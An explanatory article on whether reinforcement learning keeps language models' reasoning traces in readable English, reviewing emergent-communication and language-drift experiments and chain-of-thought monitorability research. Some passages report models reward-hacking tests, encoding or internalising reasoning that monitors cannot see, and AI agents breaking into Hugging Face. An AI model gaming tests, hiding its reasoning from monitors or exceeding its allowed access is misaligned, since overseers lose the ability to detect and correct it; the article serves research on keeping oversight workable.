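# Will reinforcement learning pressure keep reasoning traces in human-readable language?

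## What is a readable reasoning trace, and why might reward change its language?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. A model solving an equation may write several pages of algebra, false starts and checks before giving a number. The software developer Armin Ronacher says that traces "really are just text", although the industry has made them sound exotic. The model writes its trace in a marked scratchpad, which companies usually hide from users, and then writes its reply in the same kind of text.

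That text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over huge amounts of human writing and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that a human wrote next slightly more probable. Fleuret (2023), in *Strange Minds*, describes the result as a simple program that captures the statistical structure of billions of pages. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model with 32 billion parameters, describes pretraining on 8 trillion tokens. A model fresh from this stage writes human language because it has been trained only on human writing.

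Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and doesn't require example text for the model to copy. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score is normally an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result and not on the wording that led to it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) formalizes this condition as a reward that depends on the written sequence only through its last token.

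*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model a short template that asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting the tags in the right places. DeepSeek did not constrain the reasoning itself because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. It also avoided using a second neural network as a judge, since models under long training tend to find ways to fool such judges. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Apart from a light KL penalty (a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model), nothing in this training constrained how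 the traces were worded.

### Why people want to read traces

People who oversee AI systems care about reasoning traces because they often reveal misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models exploiting a flaw in a test frequently write in the trace that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can flag such a trace, and developers can then block the action or investigate it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI said that its trace monitor would probably have caught them had it been running. Davies and Bearman (2026) add in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the safeguard works only while the monitor can understand the trace.

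Three properties of a reasoning trace are easy to confuse. Legibility is how well a human, or a weaker model standing in for one, can follow the text. Davies and Bearman propose having a language model grade legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), ignoring correctness, after the grader has been calibrated against human ratings. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what the model is doing, so it depends on the overseer as well as on the trace.

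A legible trace can still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might take its answer from a hint in the question but write a derivation that never mentions the hint. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call this post-hoc rationalisation. They list it alongside encoded reasoning, where innocent-looking text conceals the intermediate steps, and internalised reasoning, where the steps no longer appear in the text. Outcome reward does little to prevent unfaithful traces. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, question the common assumption that a trace trained with outcome reward shows how the model reached its answer.

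A monitor can also fail when the trace is readable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models judge security analyses written by another model. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. For one of the models studied, their verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas always voting "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, the trace claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The jury unanimously accepted this, although no overflow can occur because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. The jury could read the trace but lacked the competence to recognize the error. Readable language is therefore necessary for a monitor that works by reading the trace, but it doesn't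 ensure that the monitor will catch mistakes.

### How reward reaches the words

The usual training method is the policy gradient. In words: draw a sample from the model, compare its reward with a baseline, and make every token in the sample more probable if the reward was above the baseline or less probable if it was below, in proportion to the gap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a form for language models that comes to this:

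$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\,\bigl(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n\bigr), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_i \mid q, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the sample, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Each $g_i$ is the direction to move the parameters to make token $w_i$ more probable, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change training makes to the parameters, up to a step-size factor. $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. The factor $(R-b)$ is outside the bracket, so the same number multiplies every token's term.

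DeepSeek's version draws 16 attempts at each question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in a right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.73, and every token in a wrong one about −0.58. If a right attempt contains both the step that solved the problem and a passage where the model repeated the same word a dozen times, both get +1.73. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) describes the same mismatch in traces of thousands of tokens, where decisive steps and near-automatic continuations receive identical credit. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the blogger 1a3orn (2025) compares it to an athlete who wins in red socks and wears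 them to every important match afterwards.

Even with equal credit, a useless habit grows only if it appears in a larger share of the right attempts than of the wrong ones. If the stumble appears in one of the 4 right attempts and three of the 12 wrong ones, the upward push of 1.73 cancels the three downward pushes of 0.58, and the habit stays roughly where it was. If it appears in two of the right attempts and three of the wrong ones, it grows. That can happen by luck in a small group, or because stumbling and success both tend to follow something else, such as a long stretch of good work.

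Meta's *CWM* paper reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and fades early in training, but it can increase later, when some samples that contain it happen to succeed and training reinforces them. This was especially common in long software engineering tasks. Even text that looks purposeful may be partly habit. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that suppressing the internal signal behind interruptions such as "wait" roughly halved their number in several families of models and left accuracy unchanged. DeepSeek interpreted a sudden rise in "wait" during R1-Zero's training as a sign that the model was learning to reflect.

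However, training can amplify only what the model already produces occasionally. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models of at most 85 million parameters in a puzzle world where the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success that used the action, and with about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning it. If the finding carries over to much larger models, a private language has to appear in a model's samples and succeed there before reward can reinforce it, and a model trained on trillions of tokens of human text will seldom produce one by chance.

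### Four objects and four words

A reward for successful communication can favor using a different word for each object without favoring any particular word for it, as a small game shows. A speaker sees one of four objects, a cup, a dog, a hat or a tree, and says one of the four words "cup", "dog", "hat" and "tree". A listener hears the word and picks an object. Both earn 1 if the pick is right and 0 otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis described games of this type in 1969, and *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) states that any code that gives each object its own word allows perfect communication.

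The speaker has four words to choose from for the cup, then three for the dog, two for the hat and one for the tree, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible codes. If the listener learns along with the speaker, it can adapt to any of them, so all 24, including English, earn full reward. If the developers instead teach the listener English and then freeze it, the reward depends on how many words keep their English meaning.

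| Code | How many of the 24 | Reward, listener learns along | Reward, frozen English listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two words swapped | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One word keeps its meaning | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| No word keeps its meaning | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the pair starts out in English. With the learning listener, the reward does not push them away from English. But if training accidentally swaps "cup" and "hat" and the listener adjusts, the new code earns the same reward, so the reward does not push them back to English either. With the frozen listener, the same swap halves the reward, and training undoes it.

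A model reading its own trace looks more like the speaker with the learning listener, because the same network writes and reads the trace, and every update can change how it does both. If "hence" slowly came to mean "the last line was wrong", the final answers could still be right. The program that checks those answers acts as a frozen listener, but it reads only the answer, so it keeps the answer's notation fixed without constraining the language of the trace.

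The comparison is imperfect because the four words in the game are bare labels, whereas a pretrained model has many associations with "hence", and any new meaning has to compete with them. Korbak and colleagues call this inherited tendency a strong "natural language prior" and credit it with keeping current traces understandable, but they warn that heavier training on outcome rewards might weaken it. 1a3orn, replying to a reader who expected hidden codes, asked why a model would build a new channel when English already has so many shades of meaning to use. The game therefore shows that outcome reward permits a private code, but experiments are needed to find out how often training produces one.

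### Four routes away from plain English

Odd-looking traces can arise in different ways. One is drift that brings no benefit, where useless tokens are reinforced because they appear in successful samples, or word use changes at random because nothing constrains it. In that case, 1a3orn argues, deleting the odd tokens should hardly hurt performance, and penalising the random changes should not hurt it at all.

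A model may also compress its reasoning, writing "chk 7|n" where it used to write "now we need to check whether 7 divides n". This saves tokens, and deleting those that remain should hurt performance considerably. Outcome reward alone does not encourage compression; R1-Zero's traces got longer. The pressure comes from a limit or penalty on length. For example, Meta's team reduced the reward for correct solutions that exceeded a soft limit, initially 8,000 tokens, and relaxed the limit as training went on.

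A model may also switch between human languages. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace, which DeepSeek attributed to pretraining on both. This is the mildest loss of readability, because a bilingual reader or a translation program can recover the meaning.

Finally, a model may reason in its internal activations instead of in text, which is called latent reasoning. Any text it still writes can be flawless English, so the wording won't reveal that some of the reasoning is missing.

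A trace's language can start to change for one reason and keep changing for another. 1a3orn imagines filler that first appears by accident, survives because it happens to break up repetitive reasoning, and ends up carrying real content. In the same post, 1a3orn finds it hard to see how deliberate concealment from human readers would arise where developers leave the content of the trace out of training.

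### Three kinds of drift

Researchers were calling the general problem "language drift" before reasoning models existed. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used the term for agents that are pretrained on natural language and then trained for a reward unrelated to language, after which their messages can move radically away from natural language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, divided language drift into three kinds. They used a picture version of the game above, in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener must identify it. For example, the correct picture might show a red cup on a shelf.

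Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency, as when the speaker says "cup cup the on on red". Semantic drift is a change in what words mean. The speaker says "The red cup is under the shelf", which is grammatical, but the speaker and listener have come to use "under" to mean "on". Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the listener takes from a message and what a person would. Suppose the listener has to pick one of two pictures, both containing a red cup, and the speaker says "There is a red cup". The sentence is fluent and true, but a person could only guess which picture it refers to. The listener picks correctly every time because in training that sentence went with the darker picture.

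The three kinds of drift differ in how hard they are to notice. A reader can spot structural drift from the text alone, but has to compare the text with the picture to spot semantic drift. Pragmatic drift becomes apparent only when a human takes the listener's role and does worse than the trained partner on the same messages. In a reasoning trace, pragmatic drift might take the form of a stock phrase such as "let me double-check" that readers skim past but that has become the model's cue to switch methods. Text with structural drift would lose points on a 0-to-4 legibility scale, but text with only semantic or pragmatic drift could get full marks.

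## What happened to English when agents were rewarded only for succeeding together?

In the game with four objects, two agents that learned together could earn full reward with any of 24 codes, only one of which was English. Experiments published between 2017 and 2019 show which codes agents learned in training. In some experiments the agents began with no language, while in others they first learned English from people and then trained for a reward that didn't depend on whether they used it.

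### Codes invented from nothing

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, built a two-agent game around 64 objects, each with one of four colors, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or solid. The answerer sees the object. The questioner doesn't, but knows which two attributes to report, such as color and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer sends one back. Then the questioner names the two values. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both values are right and -10 otherwise. The symbols mean nothing at the start, so any meaning has to come from training, which uses the policy gradient.

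A person designing a code for this game would probably have one question for each attribute and one answer for each value. In such a compositional code, each part of a message has its own meaning, and the parts can be combined. Anyone who knows the symbols for "red" and "square" can describe a red square without having seen one. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them for this ability on the rest.

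With 64 symbols each, the agents learned to play perfectly on the training objects, but with a very different code. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two turns to send something like a serial number for the object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. Two turns allow 64 × 64 = 4,096 different numbers, far more than 64 objects need. The agents had no numbers for objects they had never seen, and they named both attributes correctly in only 25.6% of tests on those objects, compared with about 6% for blind guessing.

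The researchers then cut the vocabularies to 3 questions and 12 answers, one question per attribute and one answer per value. The agents still didn't use them that way. The questioner used its first symbol to identify the pair of attributes it needed. The answerer then had 16 combinations of values to tell apart, and 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of symbols to do it with. The meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first. Accuracy on new objects rose to 38.5%.

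A compositional code appeared only after Kottur and colleagues reduced the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both rounds. The questioner used "X" to ask about color and "Y" to ask about shape, and the answerer's "1" meant blue after "X" and triangle after "Y". Accuracy on new objects reached 74.4%.

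The agents scored 100% on the training objects with all three codes, so the reward gave them no reason to prefer the compositional one. They adopted it once the restrictions removed the easier alternatives. Even then, a person would need a small dictionary to follow the conversation.

### Bots that bargained in English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, started from English instead. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a handful of books, hats and balls between them. Each person saw only their own point value for each kind of item, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each of them. If the two reported different deals at the end, both got nothing. The team trained a small network to imitate these dialogues, then had it negotiate against a copy of itself and used reinforcement learning to reward it for the points it won.

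When the training updated both copies, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this in one sentence, without measurements. The best-known sample comes from an article in the magazine Fast Co. Design, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes. One bot says "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and goes on repeating "to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine that there was "no reward to sticking to English language". As with the speaker and the learning listener in the four-object game, odd usage didn't lower the copies' reward if both adapted to it.

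Lewis and colleagues remedied this by freezing one copy of the model after it had learned to imitate people and training only the other. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. Facebook, whose AI lab ran the project, said in its announcement that both measures were meant to stop the bots from developing their own language. To check the result, the team measured the model's perplexity on human-written messages. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent, on average, to choosing the next word from five equally likely options. Reinforcement learning raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.86. The experiment doesn't show how much each measure contributed, because the researchers used them together.

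Freezing the partner created a different problem. The trained agent's average score against the frozen copy rose from 5.4 to 7.1, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because more conversations ended without a deal. Agents trained or programmed to pursue points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen copy than on people. The strongest version, which also simulated possible continuations before choosing a message, often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest it did this because such openings usually came at the end of the human dialogues, so a partner that had learned from those dialogues would be unlikely to keep bargaining after one. The words were ordinary English, but the agent was using them for their effect on one particular model, which comes close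 to pragmatic drift.

Facebook's team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs that drifted from English and changed the training. A company spokesperson gave the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, adding that the private language was not what the researchers had set out to study. In the popular version, Facebook shut the bots down in alarm when they invented a language. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) describes a wave of such stories in British newspapers, with the Mirror calling robot intelligence "dangerous". Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down."

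### A translation game with English in the middle

A negotiation is a poor place to measure drift, because no message is the single right one. An unusual sentence might be bad English or a shrewd move. Lee and colleagues solved this by turning translation into a game. A speaker network receives a French photo caption and translates it into English. A listener network sees only the English message and translates it into German. The speaker's reward is

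$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German caption} \mid \text{English message})$$

The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the correct German caption after reading the message. If a better message raises that probability from 1% to 10%, the reward rises by about 2.3. The policy gradient adjusts the speaker to increase this reward, which includes no measure of the message's English. Meanwhile, ordinary supervised training adjusts the listener to make the correct German more probable, whatever the message looks like.

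Before the game began, the speaker had learned to translate French into English, and the listener English into German, from a collection of translated TED talks. The game used Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. Lee and colleagues kept the human English captions out of the training and used them only for scoring. They could therefore compare the speaker's messages with those captions to measure how far the language had drifted, and separately compare the listener's output with the human German captions to measure how well the pair performed the task.

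Both comparisons use BLEU, the standard automatic score for translations, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced. BLEU measures how many of a translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\bigl(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\bigr) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word runs that match the reference, $c$ is the length of the translation, and $r$ is the length of the reference. The middle factor penalizes translations that are too short. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a correct word doesn't help.

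One human caption in the experiment was "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". After training on the reward alone, the speaker sent "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. After training with two added constraints, described in the next part, it sent "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

| Runs that match the human caption | Reward alone | Both constraints |
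|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 13 | 10 of 11 |
| Two words | 2 of 12 | 7 of 10 |
| Three words | 1 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| Four words | 0 of 10 | 1 of 8 |

If the full stop is not counted, the first message scores 0 and the second scores about 40. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before applying the formula, so one sentence without a four-word match doesn't reduce the overall score to zero.

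BLEU has well-known faults. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) points out that it measures only surface overlap, so a good translation in different words can score badly when there is only one reference. This game had only one English caption per photo, so writing "kid" for "child" would lower a speaker's score as much as writing "rock". *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a sound translation and a partial word salad get identical scores. A small difference in BLEU is therefore weak evidence of a difference in readability. The differences in this experiment were large, and Lee and colleagues backed them up with examples, word counts and a second measure, the probability that a separate language model assigned to the messages.

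### How far the language moved

Training on the reward alone raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and cut the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. The table shows these results alongside those of the alternatives Lee and colleagues tried. Where it gives a range, they repeated the experiment with four language models.

| Training | English BLEU (higher means less drift) | German BLEU (higher means more success) |
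|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward + images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward + language model | 21.63 to 25.05 | 26.88 to 27.67 |
| Reward + language model + images | 23.65 to 26.24 | 27.82 to 28.08 |
| Direct French to German, no English | – | 30.73 |

Most of the improvement in German required no drift in English. With the speaker frozen, training the listener alone raised the German score to 22.37, because the listener had been trained on talks and had not yet adapted to captions. Letting the speaker change too, without constraint, raised the German score by only another 2.1 points and lowered the English score by 14.8.

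Some of it was plain repetition. A speaker ends its message by producing a special end-of-sentence token, but the reward did not specifically encourage this. Lee and colleagues found that the speaker tended to repeat the same token until its messages became extremely long. This did not hurt the listener, since its supervised training separately taught it when to end the German sentence. But long messages automatically lower BLEU because most of their words have no match in the reference. To limit this effect, the researchers capped each message at the length of its French sentence. The six "tables" in the example are the repetitions that fit within that cap. The policy gradient reinforces the last "table" in a successful message as much as the first.

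Word counts show the same pattern. On captions, the average number of different words per message fell from 12.0 before the game to 9.2 after training on the reward alone. Across the whole test set, though, the speaker's vocabulary grew from 2,867 different words to 3,197. The speaker used the most common English words much less than people do, possibly because words like "the" do little to distinguish one caption from another. It also often left out small grammatical words, especially "to", which it produced only 22% of the time when the human reference contained it.

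Other changes affected meaning. In one training run, the speaker began to write "punk" instead of "child". For example, it sent "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener correctly produced the German for "a child is sitting on a rock". In the 35 development captions where the English reference contained "child", this speaker used "punk" 15 times. None of the training data linked the two words, so the agents had acquired the new meaning while playing. This is semantic drift, like the swapped words in the four-object game, but these networks started with a full English vocabulary.

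The example of the man in the black jacket is harder to interpret. The speaker's message omitted the word "man", but the listener's German sentence mentioned a man and turned the jacket into a shirt. Perhaps "teaching" had become a private code for "man", or perhaps the listener guessed correctly because captions mention men so often. It can be hard to tell which from the outside.

### Fluent sentences that lost the meaning

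Lee and colleagues tried two regularizers, which are additions to training meant to keep the language near its starting point. One rewarded the speaker for fluency, measured by how probable its word sequences were in English. They trained a separate language model on English text, took the logarithm of the probability it gave each message, multiplied that by an adjustable weight, and added the result to the speaker's reward. They tried language models trained on Wikipedia articles, on two collections of photo captions, and on all three together.

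The other regularizer rewarded English messages that matched the photograph. A network trained to pair photos with captions estimated the probability of the correct photo given the English message, and the reward also included the logarithm of that probability. The speaker never saw the photo, so it had to translate the French well enough for the network to identify it.

With the fluency reward, the English score recovered from 12.38 to between 21.63 and 25.05, but much of that recovery was grammar. The speaker reproduced 84% of the periods in the references, up from 36%, and 72% of the articles and similar words, up from 57%. Nouns and verbs hardly changed, going from 38% to 39% and from 17% to 18%, and adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. These figures come from TED talks rather than captions, but the caption about the old man shows the same pattern. With the fluency reward, the message became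 "a old man in a jacket looking on the table". It reads well apart from "a old", but it omits that the jacket is black, and so does the listener's German.

This happens because the fluency reward measures only whether a message sounds like English. The language model that scores the message doesn't see the French, so it can't check whether the meaning is right. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion", but "democracy is a political system" would also satisfy a fluency constraint. The speaker even learned to raise its fluency score by adding quotation marks, which are common in the text such models learn from but rare in captions.

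Adding the photo reward raised the English score with all four language models, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Recall rose to 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives. Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" in these runs. The language model assigned the messages a slightly lower probability than those produced with the fluency reward alone, but they were closer to the human captions. A monitor that checked only fluency would therefore have scored the less accurate messages higher.

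More English text did not make up for the missing photos. With the language model trained on all three collections, the English score was 23.60 without the photo reward and 24.75 with it. Without the fluency reward, the photo reward raised the score only from 12.38 to 14.20. Lee and colleagues point out that BLEU mainly measures surface wording, so a message could convey the photo's content better without gaining many points.

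### Why the constrained agents translated better

The agents did better at their task when they were also rewarded for writing fluent English. Every version with a fluency reward beat the unconstrained pair in German, by 2.4 to 3.6 points. Freezing the speaker instead preserved its English perfectly, but left the German score 2.1 points below the unconstrained pair's.

Lee and colleagues explain the gain by the number of possible codes. When the reward depends only on the German, the speaker mainly has to get the content words across and can neglect grammar. Requiring both grammatical messages and a link to the photo narrows the choice to a smaller, more stable set of messages. Their paper doesn't explain why stability should help, but the design suggests that messages close to English let the listener keep using what it has already learned about the language. Each time "child" becomes "punk",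 part of that learning becomes useless, and the listener must learn a replacement while the speaker keeps changing. A reasoning model has less to gain in this way because the same network writes and reads the trace.

The constraints also brought in outside information, which may explain part of the gain. The caption-trained language models and the photo-matching network had learned from material much like the test captions, and the unconstrained pair had no access to it. This can't explain the whole gain, because a language model trained only on Wikipedia also improved the German score by 2.4 points. But the photo reward alone improved it by 1.7 points while the English stayed nearly as bad as before, so an added reward can help without making the text readable. With only three runs, though, that 1.7-point gain is not much larger than the usual variation between runs.

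A recent mathematical result seems to contradict the idea that limiting language drift can increase reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such a limit always restricts the reward a model can reach. They measure drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, comparing the traces and answers a person would write with those of the model. For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a model to earn more reward than the best model within the original limit.

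The proof depends more on the answers than on the wording. A model earns the highest possible reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, and the divergence grows without bound as the model's probability of giving those answers approaches zero. Suppose people get a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time. A model that gets it right 99% of the time has a divergence of about 0.14, and one that gets it right 99.99% has a divergence of about 0.60, even if both write their traces exactly as people do.

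Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this is still language drift, because a trace that would lead people to a wrong answer but leads the model to a right one no longer means what it used to. That is a reasonable use of the term, but Lee and colleagues measured something different, namely whether the wording had moved away from human captions.

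The two results also differ in that the theorem concerns the highest reward any model could reach under a limit, while the translation experiment measured the reward that training reached from a particular starting point. All of the pairs that translated through English scored below the 30.73 that a network of the same size reached when it learned to translate French directly into German. Since the pairs had room for improvement, a constraint could lower the highest possible reward and still help training get closer to it. Sullivan and Koller do not establish how much a given limit would reduce reward in practice, and their experiments did not test this theorem.

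### Small networks and short captions

The translation agents were tiny by current standards. Each was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries its memory forward, here as 256 numbers. The captions were about a dozen words long. Lee and colleagues ran each reinforcement learning setup three times, and the English scores within a setup typically varied by 1 or 2 points. The fall of almost 15 points under the reward alone is far too large to be chance variation among three runs. The advantage of adding photos is less certain. It passed a significance test, but the test compared sentences from only one run of each kind, so it didn't account for variation between runs.

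*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), which proposes a training schedule to counter drift, reproduced the main finding in the same French, English and German game. Unconstrained agents gained 11.3 points in German and lost 10.2 in English. These agents learned by a different method, which passes the training signal through the message itself instead of using the policy gradient, so the drift doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. It appears when both agents can change and nothing ties their messages to English.

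A much larger pretrained model behaved differently in the bargaining game. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play each other in batches of 500 games. After each batch, they trained the model to imitate the dialogues that had earned above-average rewards, repeating the cycle up to ten times. In the main experiments they used no human dialogues from the game and did not freeze a partner, so the setup resembled the one that had made the 2017 bots drift.

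In the original version of the game, the model's vocabulary shrank, but people could still understand it. The share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13% to 76%, and the model's average score rose from 0.8 to 4.9, whereas a private language should have made the model harder to bargain with. Most of the improvement came from following the rules and no longer inventing items, and hardly any came from better bargaining.

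In a cooperative version, where each player earned the sum of both players' points, the score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself. They also suggest that better language models may resist the harm from self-play, and that a model trained on many people's writing may behave more like a varied group of partners than a single one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also trained the model to imitate successful dialogues, which doesn't directly discourage unsuccessful ones, so the difference from 2017 may be partly due to the training method as well as the model's size.

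## Which other training methods kept agents' language from drifting?

The fluency and photo rewards that Lee and colleagues added to the translation game both need a separate network to score every message. In 2020 and 2021, other researchers tried to keep agents' English stable by changing the training procedure instead. Some kept returning to training on human examples, or had a model briefly imitate a copy of itself that had trained on the reward. Others restricted what the reward could change, or used one listener for several tasks.

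### Returning to human examples

The simplest approach is to keep training the agents on human language while also training them on the reward. Facebook did this with its bargaining bots in 2017. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020), Lowe, Gupta and colleagues called the approach supervised self-play, because the agents learn partly from human examples and partly by playing with each other. They describe the target language as one that both fits the human examples and earns a high reward. Many codes meet one of these conditions, but far fewer meet both.

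The researchers compared training schedules in two games. In the object game, a speaker sees an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and sends six words from a vocabulary of 60. The listener has to name all six values. The target language is artificial, with one word for each value. In the photo game, the listener has to pick which of ten photos the speaker is describing. The target language is English captions, cut down to a vocabulary of 100 words. In both games, they measured how well the trained listener understood an expert speaker of the target language.

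Agents that learned from human examples before playing together needed far fewer examples than agents that invented a code first and learned the human language afterwards. The game with a cup, a dog, a hat and a tree shows why. Suppose the human examples cover only "cup" and "dog". If the agents learn these first, they need two different words for the hat and the tree, which leaves only two possible codes, one of which is English. If they play first, they might settle on "dog" for the cup, "hat" for the dog, "tree" for the hat and "cup" for the tree. Later training on the human examples corrects the words for the cup and the dog but doesn't change the other two, so "cup" now means both the cup and the tree, and the code no longer works.

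Lowe and colleagues saw this in a version of the game with ten objects and ten words. Agents that started with human examples filled the gaps sensibly. Agents that started by playing solved the game with their own code, but could no longer solve it after being corrected on a few words.

Even a well-structured private code was a poor starting point for learning the target language. The team constructed artificial languages with the same structure as the target, differing only in word order and in which word went with which value. To reach 95% accuracy, an agent trained on 50 of these languages needed three times as many examples of the target language as an agent trained on 50 pairs of agents that had started with the examples.

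In the photo game, agents that learned from human captions once and then only played together did much worse than agents that kept returning to the captions. How they returned mattered less. Alternating blocks of caption training and play gave similar results to choosing between them at random, and freezing the speaker for part of the training helped slightly. Lowe and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same ranking would hold in other games. With alternating blocks, the listener's score on the target language usually fell after each block of play and rose to a new high after the next block of captions.

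Lowe and colleagues improved the results further by training 50 pairs of agents from different random starting points, then training a single agent to reproduce their behavior. This agent understood English captions better than an agent from a single pair. A majority vote among all 50 did better still, but requires running every one.

The main drawback of supervised self-play is that it needs human examples. Captions were plentiful for the agents in these games, but Sullivan and Koller point out that for reasoning models, worked examples are hardest to obtain for new kinds of reasoning task, which is where developers most need reinforcement learning.

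### Briefly imitating a rewarded copy

Seeded iterated learning needs no human text after the initial training. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* describes the procedure for two students, a speaker and a listener, that have already learned some human language.

1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the reward alone, for 4,000 steps in the translation game.
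3. Have the teacher speaker translate a set of French captions into English, choosing the most probable word each time.
4. Train the student speaker to reproduce those translations, for only 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to understand it, for 300 steps.
6. Discard the teachers and begin again with new copies of the students.

The method adapts an idea from the study of how human languages evolve. The linguist Simon Kirby simulated a language passing down generations of learners, each of whom hears only a limited number of examples from the previous generation. Regular patterns survive this limit, called the learning bottleneck, more easily than exceptions because a learner can work out a regular pattern from a few examples.

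Suppose a language has to describe 3,125 objects, each with five properties that can take five values. A regular language needs 25 words, one for each value of each property. A learner that sees 30 labelled objects encounters each word about six times, which is enough to describe objects it has never seen. If every object has its own unrelated name instead, the learner can't work out the other 3,095 names from those 30 examples.

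In seeded iterated learning, the short imitation phase creates the bottleneck. The student is more likely to pick up usages that the teacher applies consistently than occasional oddities. The teacher also filters the examples by choosing the most probable word. If a drifting teacher gives "child" a probability of 60% and "punk" 30%, it writes "child" every time, so the student never sees the new usage.

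An experiment in a small game supports this explanation. A longer imitation phase did no harm when the student imitated the teacher's chosen words, but it lowered the student's language score when the student learned the teacher's full probabilities, which would include the 30% for "punk".

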